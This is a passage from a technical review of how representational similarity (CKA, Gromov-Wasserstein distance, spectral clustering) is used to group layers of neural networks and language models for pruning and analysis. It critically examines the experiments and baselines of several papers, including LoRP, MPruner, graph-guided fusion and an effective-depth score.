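
Li and colleagues report only the accuracy after pruning, not the accuracy of the networks they started from. They write that they reran the older methods, but the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures for these methods are identical to those in the original papers, which used other starting networks. The different starting networks could easily account for accuracy differences of half a point. On ImageNet, SGLP also removed much less of the network.

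The radio-signal experiments are better controlled, because all the layer-pruning methods started from the same networks and used the same retraining. Lu and colleagues removed between 44% and 93% of the layers in nine combinations of network and data. Networks pruned with their method were more accurate than randomly pruned ones every time, by 0.19 to 3.16 percentage points. But random removal uses neither the groups nor the score that picks layers within them, so the advantage could come from either.

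The comparison on language models also fails to isolate the effect of grouping. Li and colleagues used SGLP to remove a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then briefly retrained the model. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 62.99% to 46.86%, too large a drop to support the paper's description of "closely approximating" the original model. Accuracy fell to 40.80% with ShortGPT, which doesn't use groups, and to 31.10% with random removal. But ShortGPT also scores layers differently, removing those that change the direction of their input least, and no experiment in the paper applies the SGLP score to the whole network at once.

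### Thresholds and changes between rows

*MPruner* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2024) groups layers using a similarity threshold. Starting at the input, it adds each layer to the current group if the layer's CKA with the group's first layer is at least a set value, such as 0.98. Otherwise the layer starts a new group. Comparing each layer with the group's first layer rather than the previous layer prevents many small changes from adding up to a large one within a group.

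The threshold determines how many groups there are. In the six-layer example, a threshold of 0.9 gives the two expected groups, and 0.95 leaves six single layers. A high threshold doesn't guarantee that pruning is safe, although Hu and colleagues write of "mathematical guarantees". With a threshold of 0.99, they cut a ResNet-152 from 50 residual blocks to 26, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.82% to 73.37% even after retraining. But a 12-layer BERT that sorts texts by emotion lost no accuracy when they halved it.

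Another rule looks for the boundaries directly. Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, compare neighbouring rows of the CKA matrix M:

δ(l) = ‖ M(l + 1, ·) − M(l, ·) ‖

The score for two neighbouring layers is the square root of the summed squared differences between their rows in the matrix. A peak means that the two layers relate very differently to the rest of the network. In the six-layer example, the score is 1.56 between layers 3 and 4 and 0.14 everywhere else. In the matrix with the steady decline, it is 0.24 at every position, so there is no peak at which to divide the network.

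A method that can return no boundary has an advantage over methods that always return a fixed number of groups. But a change that extends over several layers may not produce a peak, and someone has to decide how high a peak must be to count as a boundary. Goel and colleagues found several boundaries in Qwen3-4B, with two large groups in the middle, but little structure in Llama-3.1-8B apart from its first and last layers.

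They grouped layers for speculative decoding rather than pruning. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next tokens and a large one checks them. The small model receives representations from a few layers of the large one, and layers from different groups should give it more varied information. In tests with Qwen3-4B, however, choosing layers by how many directions their representations vary in, without using the group boundaries, worked best on average.

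### Groups of layers that are not neighbours

Spectral clustering does not require groups to consist of consecutive layers. It treats layers as nodes in a graph and similarities as the strengths of the links between them. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links to give each layer one or more coordinates, so that strongly linked layers get similar values. It then groups layers whose coordinates are close. In the six-layer example, the first useful coordinate is 1 for layers 1 to 3 and −1 for layers 4 to 6, so the method finds the boundary between layers 3 and 4, which the row totals don't show.

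Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, use spectral clustering in a method they call LoRP. They compute the cosine similarity between the states that enter each pair of layers, averaged over the tokens of 128 texts. In Llama, OLMo and Mistral models, similarity was concentrated among nearby layers, while in Qwen models it extended across much of the network. They conclude that no single number of clusters suits every model, and they set the number with a score:

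R = −log₂( average similarity of all pairs of different layers )

LoRP uses two clusters if R is at least 1, three if it is between 0.7 and 1, and four if it is below 0.7. Llama-3.1-8B, with an R of 1.149, therefore gets two clusters, and Qwen3-8B, with an R of 0.685, gets four.

Yun and colleagues call R a locality score, but it doesn't depend on the order of the layers. In the six-layer example, the average similarity is 0.54 and R is 0.89, so the rule would give three clusters for a matrix that plainly has two. They acknowledge that R is only a summary and that they chose the cut-offs by experiment. For three of the five models they used to choose the cut-offs, the rule gave the most accurate number of clusters. For the other two, accuracy was within 0.10 percentage points of the best. The rule also gave the best number for a sixth model, Gemma-2-9B, which they hadn't used to set the cut-offs.

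LoRP first removes the layer in each cluster that is most similar to the other members. It then keeps removing layers from whichever cluster has the highest remaining similarity. It never removes the network's first or last layer, and it does not retrain the network. Removing seven of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B raised its average perplexity from 13.69 to 27.92 with LoRP and to 262.67 with ShortGPT. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 56.65% with LoRP and 51.50% with ShortGPT. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods were almost equal in accuracy (57.21% for LoRP and 57.10% for ShortGPT).

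The clusters seem to help. When Yun and colleagues skipped the first round, which takes one layer from every cluster, Qwen3-8B's perplexity on one set of texts rose from 27.38 to 60.93. But whether LoRP looks better than Shortened LLaMA, which doesn't group layers and instead measures the effect of removing individual ones, depends on the test. Shortened LLaMA gave lower (better) average perplexity on both models but also lower benchmark accuracy.

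### Graph-guided fusion

In *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, Usama and Jung (2026) also let a group contain layers from anywhere in the network. They argue that consecutive groups miss most of the similarity in language models. In 13 models, there were 3.6 to 15.9 times as many pairs of non-neighbouring layers with a CKA of at least 0.8 as neighbouring pairs.

This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network has far more non-neighbouring pairs of layers than neighbouring ones. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, 26 of the 27 neighbouring pairs reached 0.8 (96%), but only 125 of the 351 non-neighbouring pairs did (36%). Many of those 125 may also lie within a single group of consecutive layers. A run of ten similar layers contains 36 non-neighbouring pairs and nine neighbouring ones, a ratio of four, even if distant parts of the network are not similar. The similarity between early and late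 layers in some of the matrices supports their argument better, because a group of consecutive layers cannot include both without also including the middle.

The method divides the layers into groups, called communities, one for each layer the shortened model should have. It keeps the layer in each community that changes the direction of its input most, then briefly retrains the shortened model. Despite its name, it does not merge any weights. ShortGPT scores layers the same way, but across the whole network. Because the two methods differ mainly in the grouping, comparing them isolates its effect much better than the comparison in SGLP does.

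| Model | Layers removed | Perplexity of the full model | With communities | Without groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | a third | 6.67 | 12.45 | 12.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | half | 6.67 | 26.65 | 44.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | a third | 6.40 | 11.82 | 11.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | half | 6.40 | 35.25 | 42.75 |
| Mistral-7B | half | 5.36 | 32.16 | 28.36 |

With half of the layers removed, communities gave lower perplexity on 12 of the 13 models, and the difference was statistically significant on ten, though every halved model was still much worse than the original. With a third removed, communities were slightly worse on all three models tested. Usama and Jung suggest that ranking all layers works well for small cuts, but large cuts made this way can remove too much from one part of the network. Taking one layer from each community prevents that.

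They also compared ways of forming the groups on Qwen2.5-7B, using CKA and keeping the layer in each group that was most similar to the others. Perplexity was 48.92 with communities, 82.93 with Fisher's method and 99.63 with consecutive groups of equal size. ShortGPT, which does not use groups, reached 42.53. This does not prove that Fisher's groups are worse than none, because the rule for choosing layers was poor. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same rule gave a perplexity of 449.88, compared with 35.25 when the method kept the layer that changed its input most. Each Qwen figure also comes from a single run.

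A community can combine layers from different stages of the network. One community in Qwen2.5-7B contained layers 0 to 2 and layers 25 to 27. Usama and Jung used a technique called the logit lens, applying the model's output step directly to the state after each of these layers to measure how well that state already predicted the next token. Accuracy ranged from 2% to 78%, but they describe the community as a single functional group. Their analysis lists six communities, whereas halving a 28-layer model requires 14 communities, so it may not show the division they used for pruning.

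### Choosing the number of groups

The cost in Fisher's method can't determine the number of groups, because adding a group never raises it. With every layer in its own group, the cost is zero. A common remedy is to plot the lowest cost for each number of groups and look for an elbow, the point after which more groups help little. Here are the costs over pairs for the two six-layer matrices:

| Number of groups | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
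|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sharp groups | 6.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Steady decline | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Both rows have an elbow at two groups, although only the first matrix has a boundary.

Li and colleagues set the number of groups by hand. When they varied it on ResNet-56 while keeping the same number of layers, accuracy hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the exact boundaries matter little for pruning this network. In a similar test on ResNet-110, Lu and colleagues raised the number of groups from three to seven, and accuracy rose from 61.00% to 61.73%. But every group keeps at least one layer, and the share of layers removed fell from 93% to 87%, so the larger network may explain the gain.

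In graph-guided fusion, the number of groups depends only on how many layers the new model should have. Halving a 28-layer network requires 14 groups, regardless of how many blocks of similar layers appear in its similarity matrix.

### Testing whether a boundary is real

A method that must return two groups will do so even when the matrix has no clear boundary. In the matrix with the steady decline, Fisher's method with the cost over pairs cuts after layer 3 and lowers the cost by 77%. Spectral clustering gives the layers the coordinates 1, 0.42, 0.12, −0.12, −0.42 and −1. These have no gap in the middle, but dividing them at zero gives the same two groups. Sciandra and colleagues assign the first and last layers to different groups in advance, so their method finds a boundary in every network. Networks with residual connections can realistically produce matrices with a gradual decline.

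Two studies found the same or very similar groups when the data changed. For each of two models, LoRP removed exactly the same layers when Yun and colleagues varied the number, length and source of the texts. Usama and Jung found very similar communities with web text, program code and mathematics papers. These results rule out an accident of the sample, but the groups could still come from a steady decline in similarity between layers, which an algorithm would also divide at the same points every time.

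A better check compares the matrix with a smooth version of itself, in which each entry is the average similarity of all pairs of layers that are equally far apart. This keeps the general decline with distance but removes any boundary at a particular layer. For the matrix with two sharp groups, the averages are 0.78 for neighbours, 0.6 for layers two steps apart and 0.3 for all others. The total dissimilarity within groups is still 6.9 without a cut, but the best division into two groups now reduces it only to 1.68, compared with 0.6 in the original. The cut after layer 3 therefore reduces the total by more than it would if similarity only declined gradually. The matrix with the steady decline is identical to its smooth version, so its cut gives no extra reduction.

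With real data, some difference will arise by chance. To see how much, a researcher can shuffle the entries among pairs of layers that are equally far apart in the network, divide each shuffled matrix in the same way, and check how often its best cut is at least as good as the original matrix's. Repeating the test without the most extreme inputs is also useful, because those inputs can produce block structure on their own.

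For pruning, the decisive test of similarity-based groups is a comparison with consecutive groups of equal size, using the same score to choose layers within each group. If equal groups produce a shortened network that works just as well, the benefit comes from spreading the remaining layers over the whole depth, and the similarity matrix is unnecessary. Usama and Jung tested equal groups only with their weaker rule for choosing layers, and these did worse than groups based on similarity. Whether the same holds for their better rule is unknown.

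## Layer groups checked against a known answer

Statistical checks can show that a boundary is sharper than chance, but not that it separates two different computations. Showing that requires knowing which layers perform which computation, and nobody knows this for a normally trained network. Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, therefore trained a small network in three parts so that they knew in advance what each part computed. They then applied the same grouping method to BERT after fine-tuning it (training it further on a specific task). The paper was later given a more modest title, *Representation Similarity Reveals Implicit Layer Grouping in Neural Networks*.

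### Gromov-Wasserstein distance

Gao and colleagues group layers by their Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance, which is low when two layers are alike. It takes four steps:

1. In the first layer, measure the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs. This gives a table D₁.
2. Do the same in the second layer to get D₂.
3. Match the points in the first layer with the points in the second so that the two tables agree as closely as possible.
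4. Add up the disagreement that remains.

As a formula,

GW = min over π of Σ ( D₁(i, k) − D₂(j, l) )² · π(i, j) · π(k, l)

The sum runs over all i, j, k and l. The matching π assigns a share π(i, j) of the total weight to the pairing of point i in the first layer with point j in the second. With n inputs, each point has weight 1/n, so every row and column of π sums to 1/n. If π pairs each point in the first layer with exactly one point in the second, the result is the average squared difference between corresponding distances.

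Both tables have one row and one column per input, however many units the layers have, so the method can compare a layer of 32 units with one of 512. Shifting, rotating or mirroring a layer's representations, or reordering its units, doesn't change the distances, so it doesn't affect the result. CKA shares these properties. The important difference is in step 3, where GW distance can match an input with any other, while CKA always compares it with itself.

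The earlier example with four inputs shows the drawback of this freedom. Layer A contained only the feature x and layer D only the feature y, so their CKA was 0. Their GW distance is also 0, which means a perfect match, because all the distances agree when input 2 in layer A is paired with input 3 in layer D, and input 3 with input 2. The GW distance between layer A and layer B, which holds x and a tenth of y, is 0.01. Layer A is therefore closer to D than to B by this measure, even though it shares x with B and no feature with D.

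GW distance also depends on the scale of the vectors. Doubling every vector in layer A gives a GW distance of 2 from the original, even though their CKA is still 1. Gahtan and colleagues avoid this by dividing each layer's distances by their average, a step that the formula above does not include. With this correction, they found that GW distance in the language models they studied was generally low where CKA was high, and that it grew as layers got further apart in the network.

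Free matching is useful when the right matching is in doubt. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) uses it to compare how neural networks and people represent objects, without assuming which items correspond. Within one network, the researcher already knows which representations belong to the same input. Gao and colleagues examined the matchings for five pairs of BERT layers, using 16 reviews, and found that the method had paired reviews with different reviews. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, but it means that a low distance shows only that two layers spread the reviews out in a similar shape. Individual reviews may have changed places.

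### Three sums in three blocks

The task with the known answer starts from two whole numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 58, and has three steps:

c₁ = (a + b) mod 59

c₂ = (c₁ + b) mod 31

c = (c₂ + b) mod 17

Here "mod" means the remainder after division. If a is 40 and b is 30, then c₁ is 11, c₂ is 10 and the final answer c is 6.

Gao and colleagues used a network with three transformer layers, called blocks here because the comparison also covers the steps inside them. They trained the first block to produce c₁ and b, with a temporary linear layer on top to read out the results. Then they discarded the linear layer, froze the first block and trained the second block to produce c₂ and b. They trained the third block to produce c in the same way. The finished network was 100% accurate.

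Each block has four attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run in parallel. Gao and colleagues recorded six representations in each head and seven elsewhere in the block, or 31 per block and 93 in all. They measured the GW distance between each representation and each of the three results, using 1,000 sampled inputs. They also trained linear probes to predict the results.

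| Result | Closest representation by GW distance | Distance | Representations with a perfect linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | Output of block 1 | 0.02 | 22 |
| c₂ | Output of block 2 | 0.03 | 22 |
| c | Nine, including the outputs of blocks 2 and 3 | about 0.04 | 2 |

GW distance located both intermediate results exactly where training had put them, while the probes succeeded in many places. For the final answer, c, the probes were more specific than GW distance. Nine representations matched c about equally well by GW distance, including the output of block 2, which comes before the network has computed c.

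The low GW distance between c₁ and the output of block 1 can't show that the block has added the two numbers. Over all possible inputs, a, b and c₁ each take every value from 0 to 58 equally often. GW distance ignores which input has which value, so all three are equally far from any given representation, apart from small differences due to sampling. The distance would be just as low for b, which the block only had to pass on, or for (a − b) mod 59, which no block had to compute. The match with c₂ is more informative because c₂ has 31 possible values instead of 59, but any other quantity with the same distribution would match equally well.

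### Groups that cross the known boundaries

In most networks there are no known results to compare with, so the more relevant test is whether the layers' distances from one another reveal the three parts. Since each block has 31 representations, the boundaries should be near positions 31 and 62. Gao and colleagues found three kinds of representation, in roughly these positions:

| Positions | Similar to |
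|---|---|
| 12–19 | one another and 45–51 |
| 20–44 | one another and 52–72 |
| The first and last few | mainly themselves |

They point out that there are as many kinds as functions they had trained. But the kinds don't form three consecutive runs of layers, and both known boundaries fall inside a run of similar representations, one within layers 20–44 and the other within layers 52–72.

The positions suggest that the method instead sorted the representations by type of operation, and that the number three is probably a coincidence. In a network with a single block, trained only on (a + b) mod 59, Gao and colleagues found the first major changes at positions 13 to 20, where the attention heads calculate how strongly each token should draw on the others. The same steps in a second block would be 31 positions later, at 44 to 51, almost exactly where the second run of the first kind lies. In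 a third block they would start at about 75, shortly after the run that ends at 72. The checkerboard pattern in residual networks has a similar cause.

One alternative score came closer to the known structure and marked out the last few representations in each block. It compares the same tables of distances but keeps every input matched with itself.

Comparing only block outputs would remove the differences between types of operation, but a three-block network has too few outputs to test a grouping method. A better test would use a deeper network, such as one with twelve blocks that learns each sum in four consecutive blocks.

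### The same task without separate training

Gao and colleagues also trained a three-block network on the whole task at once. It was just as accurate, but its distances were smaller and followed a different pattern. The representations from position 64 onwards, almost all of the third block, were similar to one another. The researchers suggest that the earlier blocks had left little for the last one to do.

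No linear probe recovered the intermediate results from this network. The lowest error was 52% for c₁ and 93% for c₂. Small nonlinear probes predicted both perfectly, c₁ from 16 representations and c₂ from five. That doesn't prove that the network computes these values, because a nonlinear probe may be able to compute them itself wherever a and b are still available. The network may reach the final answer without them, so nobody knows what the correct groups would be.

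A planted structure is an easy test because training the blocks separately forces each intermediate result into a form that a linear layer can read at the end of a block. A method that finds the result there may still fail on a normally trained network, whose intermediate results need not be so easy to read. Failing the easy test is more informative than passing it. GW distance missed both boundaries when it had to find the groups without being given the intermediate results, although mixing 31 types of representation may partly explain this.

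### BERT before and after fine-tuning

Gao and colleagues avoided this mixture in BERT by comparing only the outputs of its 12 layers. They fine-tuned the model to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, which raised its accuracy from 49.29% to 97.87%. Before fine-tuning, the distances between layers showed no clear groups. Afterwards, the distances showed a large change at layer 9, and spectral clustering divided the network into layers 1–8 and layers 9–12. Fine-tuning with three different random seeds gave broadly the same groups.

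Gao and colleagues find the lack of groups before fine-tuning unsurprising, since the model classified reviews no better than chance. But BERT had already been trained to predict missing words, even though it had not yet learned to classify reviews, so its layers were already computing something. If that computation has stages, GW distance did not reveal them.

The late group formed from the output backwards. After 300 training steps, only the last layer differed clearly from the others. Layers 9, 10 and 11 became distinct later, in the matrices for 3,000 and 15,000 steps. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the first major differences were at layers 10 and 11, and layer 12 formed its own group.

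Good performance did not require a strong division into groups. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT while removing 95% of its weights. Its layers differed less from one another than those of any of the other fine-tuned models, but it still reached 96.22% accuracy on Yelp.

CKA showed similar groups in the fine-tuned BERT, though with more variation inside each group, so the free matching was not essential for finding them. The two measures differed more on a nine-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, where GW distance showed three or four clear groups and CKA changed gradually with depth. Gao and colleagues consider the CKA result not very informative, but that network has no known grouping to check against, so the clearer groups may not be more accurate.

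### Freezing and shortening BERT

To test the boundary after layer 8, Gao and colleagues froze the early layers and fine-tuned only the later ones, together with the classifier.

| Layers fine-tuned | Accuracy on Yelp | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 97.87% | |
| 8–12 | 97.47% | 0.40 points |
| 9–12 | 97.43% | 0.04 points |
| 10–12 | 97.19% | 0.24 points |
| 11–12 | 96.70% | 0.49 points |
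| 12 | 93.11% | 3.59 points |

They emphasise that freezing layer 9 reduced accuracy six times as much as freezing layer 8. By the same reasoning, the boundary between layers 10 and 11 should be even clearer, since freezing layer 11 reduced accuracy seven times as much as freezing layer 10. The losses grow faster and faster towards the output, and nothing in the table singles out layer 8.

The results show that fine-tuning the later layers is nearly enough for this task, but not whether fine-tuning only the early layers would work just as well. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) makes this comparison for BERT and another model, XLNet. On all tasks but one, freezing the lower layers gave better results than freezing the upper ones. On SST-2, models with the bottom six layers frozen did at least as well as models with no frozen layers.

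In the second test, Gao and colleagues kept only the first few layers of the original BERT and fine-tuned them. On Yelp, four layers reached 97.86%, almost exactly the accuracy of all twelve. They connect this to the size of the late group, which also has four layers. But the shortened network consisted of layers 1–4, which all belong to the early group. The test shows that four layers are enough to classify Yelp reviews, but not what layers 9–12 do in the full network.

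The SST-2 results are also erratic. A two-layer network, the same size as the late group for that task, reached 91.86% accuracy, compared with 92.40% for the full model. Networks with four and eight layers both scored 90.25%. There is no obvious reason why accuracy should fall and then stay the same as layers are added, so the differences may largely reflect variation between training runs.

### Early and late groups in RoBERTa and ALBERT

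Three years earlier, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, found a similar division in two relatives of BERT. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT on twelve language tasks and compared the layers with CKA. The early layers resembled one another, as did the late layers, but the two groups had little in common. ELECTRA, another relative of BERT, was an exception. The late layers were also unlike any layer of the model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had produced new representations in them.

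Because the late layers were so similar, Phang and colleagues suspected that the last few contributed little. They found that discarding the top few layers of a fine-tuned model did not hurt performance, even with no further training.

This is consistent with the freezing test, in which BERT did worse when fewer of its late layers could change. Freezing shows where fine-tuning can most easily adapt the network to a new task, while deletion shows which layers the network still needs after fine-tuning. If the first layers of the late group already separate positive from negative reviews, the remaining ones add little, much like the tunnel layers in image classifiers.

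ALBERT is a useful case because all its layers share the same weights, so fine-tuning cannot change the late layers' weights more than the early layers'. Nor can the two groups correspond to two separately learned sets of weights. The groups must come from applying the same layer repeatedly. A small change in the shared weights could have little effect at first but grow into a large one over many repetitions.

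### Stages of computation or the reach of fine-tuning

The late group in a fine-tuned model could be a stage of processing in which the network applies general information about language to the task. It could also just be the run of layers, ending at the last layer, whose representations fine-tuning has changed. Most of the evidence fits the second explanation, since the group was absent before fine-tuning and grew backwards from the last layer.

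The extent of the change also depends on the task. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) compared fine-tuned models with the original BERT. Models trained to answer questions or to judge whether one sentence follows from another differed mainly in the top layers. A model trained to analyse the grammatical links between words began to diverge at about layer 5. Fixed roles for the layers of the original BERT would not by themselves predict that the layer where divergence begins varies with the task, although grammar may well depend on information that is most accessible in earlier layers.

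Larger language models also change most near the output when fine-tuned. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared OLMo2-32B before and after fine-tuning. The CKA between the two versions of each layer stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the layers where CKA changes abruptly are also the most easily changed by fine-tuning. A boundary in a similarity matrix may therefore help predict where fine-tuning will have the largest effect.

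The layers that change most are not always the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned several OLMo2 models one fifth of the layers at a time, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. On school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% when they trained one of the middle fifths and 28% when they trained every layer. The smallest model scored 13.5% when they trained only the fifth nearest the output, compared with 19% for all layers. These results differ from those on Yelp, perhaps because sorting reviews into two classes requires much less new computation than solving mathematics problems.

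Zhao and colleagues suggest that late layers change most because the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it travels back to earlier layers. Gao and colleagues offer a similar explanation for BERT. Neither study tests this explanation directly. If it is right, a layer's position could determine how much the layer changes, whether or not the network solves the task there.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested the link between change and importance in four language models fine-tuned on six data sets, including Yelp and SST-2. They again found the largest changes in representations in the final layers. To find the components that mattered for the task, they estimated how much the output would change if a connection carried the signal from an altered input, such as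 a review with its emotional words masked. They then checked the estimates by replacing the signals in the connections they had estimated to be most important, and this did far more damage than replacing the same number at random.

The important components were concentrated in a few layers, but these were often not the layers that had changed most, and the amount of change was only weakly related to importance. These models generate text and are built somewhat differently from BERT, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it is still a good reason not to assume that the late group in a fine-tuned BERT is where the model computes whether a review is positive.

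## How much similarity arises without shared function?

The late layers of a fine-tuned BERT are similar to one another, but this similarity is hard to interpret without knowing how similar they would be if each did something different. In a network with residual connections, they would still be fairly similar, because their states share all the earlier updates. Gahtan and colleagues derive an exact baseline for this effect and compare sixteen language models with it.

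### Layers with unrelated updates

Imagine a network in which the state after layer i is simply the sum of the first i updates. All updates have the same covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each unit varies and how the units vary together. Updates from different layers are uncorrelated, so no weighted sum of one layer's update helps to predict another's. The CKA between layer i and a later layer j then follows in three steps:

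1. Covariances of uncorrelated terms add up, so the covariance matrix of state i is iΣ and that of state j is jΣ.
2. State j is state i plus updates that are uncorrelated with it. The covariance between the two states comes only from the part they share, so it is also iΣ.
3. Inserting these matrices into the CKA formula leaves only the two layer numbers.

CKA(i, j) = ‖iΣ‖² / ( ‖iΣ‖ · ‖jΣ‖ ) = i / j

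Layers 1 and 2 have a similarity score of 0.5, while layers 31 and 32 score 0.97. Yet layer 32's update is the same size as layer 2's and just as unrelated to everything before it. The later pair scores higher only because the update is a smaller part of a larger sum.

If the updates differ in size, the same steps give a score equal to the norm of the earlier state's covariance matrix divided by the norm of the later state's. A large embedding at the start therefore raises all the scores. If it counts for as much as ten updates, layers 1 and 2 score 11/12, or 0.92. A single huge update lowers the score at that layer, but the scores after it stay near 1 because the later updates are small by comparison. That would produce the pattern in *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026), where the CKA of neighbouring layers in one language model falls to 0.162 between layers 5 and 6 and is close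 to 1 from then on.

### Groups in a network without stages

Suppose this imaginary network has 32 layers, and a researcher groups them so that every pair in a group scores at least 0.8. Starting from the first layer and making each group as long as possible gives eleven groups: 1, 2, 3, 4–5, 6–7, 8–10, 11–13, 14–17, 18–22, 23–28 and 29–32. A group that starts at layer i can extend as far as layer 1.25i, so groups get wider with depth until the network ends. This makes the network look as if it changes quickly at first and then settles into long stages, although every layer contributes equally.

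MPruner's threshold rule gives the same groups at 0.8, because the lowest score in a group is always the one between its first and last layers. At MPruner's stricter setting of 0.98, the rule groups none of this network's layers. Neighbouring layers would reach that score only from layer 49 onwards, so the same threshold can produce late groups in a deep network and none in a shallower one built on the same principle.

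Fisher's method with the cost over pairs also finds a division. Its best cut into two groups comes after layer 14 and lowers the cost by 67%, from 248 to 80.7. But the best cut of the matrix's smooth version, in which equally distant pairs all have the same score, lowers the cost to nearly the same value, 80.0, so the cut after layer 14 does not mark a real boundary. The rule of Goel and colleagues, which looks for large differences between neighbouring rows, finds no peak inside the network. The difference shrinks steadily from 0.93 at the first pair of layers to 0.11 at the last.

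Neighbouring layers can be very similar in real networks too. Sciandra and colleagues found that the CKA between consecutive layers was often uniformly high, so its lowest points were a poor guide to where to split the network.

### The effective-depth score

Gahtan and colleagues condense the whole similarity matrix into one number, the effective depth. They average the CKA of all pairs of layers that are k steps apart, weight each average by 1 − k/L, where L is the number of layers, and combine the results. Since there are L − k such pairs, the weights undo the averaging, and the formula reduces to

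effective depth = L² / (sum of all entries in the matrix)

Dividing 1 by the average entry of the layer-by-layer CKA matrix gives 1 if all layers are identical by CKA, and L, the number of layers, if every pair of different layers has a CKA of 0. Reordering the layers does not change the result, so it cannot show where the boundaries between groups are.

For unrelated updates of equal size, the scores of layer j with all earlier layers are 1/j, 2/j and so on up to (j − 1)/j, and they add up to (j − 1)/2. Over all layers this makes L(L − 1)/4. Counting each pair twice and adding the L ones on the diagonal gives L(L + 1)/2, so

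effective depth = 2L / (L + 1)

The effective depth is 1.82 for 10 layers, 1.94 for 32 and 1.98 for 100, and it stays below 2 for any number of layers. Each layer could still be adding something entirely new, so an effective depth of 1.94 doesn't mean that a 32-layer model uses only two layers.

### Sixteen language models

Gahtan and colleagues ran 10,000 passages of educational web text through five Pythia models, three OLMo-2 models, five Qwen3.5 models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-12B. They averaged each layer's states over the tokens of a passage, so each passage is one row of the matrix. The gap is the percentage by which the effective depth is below the reference. For the last column of the table, they rescaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging.

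| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Reference | Gap | Gap with rescaled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 1.42 | 1.92 | 26% | 42% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.15 | 1.94 | 41% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 24% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 21% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 1.09 | 1.94 | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.97 | 32% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 | −18% | 34% |

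All of the sixteen models except Gemma-3-12B fall below the reference, by 21% to 44%, so their layers are more alike than unrelated updates of equal size would make them. But much of the striking similarity in a heatmap comes from the architecture. Neighbouring layers score 0.90 on average in the 32-layer reference, and between 0.96 and 0.99 in the five 32-layer models.

Gahtan and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that language models waste most of their depth. They compare accumulation against the reference, but don't treat the reference as a target or a statistical null hypothesis. They also don't use effective depth to prune models or measure their ability. Within the Qwen3.5 family, models with a lower ratio of effective depth to actual depth did better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (r = −0.90). But the largest model also has the most layers, which by itself lowers the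 ratio.

### Very long vectors at the first token

In many language models, the first token's vector is far longer than the others, up to 310 times as long in Llama-3.1-8B and up to 203 times in Mistral-7B. These vectors can distort CKA much as the dominant images do in wide image classifiers.

Llama always receives the same marker at the start of a text, and tokens can draw only on earlier tokens, so the marker's vector is identical in every passage. Centring would remove its contribution to the passage averages if all passages were equally long. When lengths vary, the vector has twice the weight in the average of a passage with half as many tokens, so some of the measured similarity may reflect only passage length.

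Gahtan and colleagues checked the result in three ways:

- **Equal lengths:** With every token's vector rescaled, all sixteen models fell below the reference.
- **Second token only:** Fifteen models did, with the six-layer Pythia-70M as the exception. This is a narrow test, since the second token's vector can depend only on the first two tokens.
- **Leading components removed:** All sixteen models fell below the reference without the first principal component of each layer, and also without the first three.

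Long vectors therefore do not cause the gap, but they seem to cause many of the differences between models, which Gahtan and colleagues attribute mainly to model families. Llama and Mistral start about 20 points behind OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3.5-4B, and rescaling the tokens removes almost all of that difference.

The cause of Gemma's unusual score is still unclear. The larger Gemma-3-27B also scores above the reference, and Gemma-3-4B scores close to it. The effect does not appear in a Gemma-3-4B with random weights or in small Gemma models after a short training run.

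### Correlated updates

The reference with equal updates is only a rough guide, because real updates vary in size and are not uncorrelated. Gahtan and colleagues therefore calculated further references that keep some of each model's measured properties. Converting their percentage gaps into effective depths gives these values:

| Model | Measured | Unrelated updates, equal sizes | Unrelated updates, real sizes | Correlated updates, real sizes |
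|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.15 | 1.94 | 3.7 | 1.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.47 | 1.94 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.54 | 1.94 | 1.8 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.34 | 1.97 | 4.3 | 1.06 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.30 | 1.96 | 4.5 | 1.21 |

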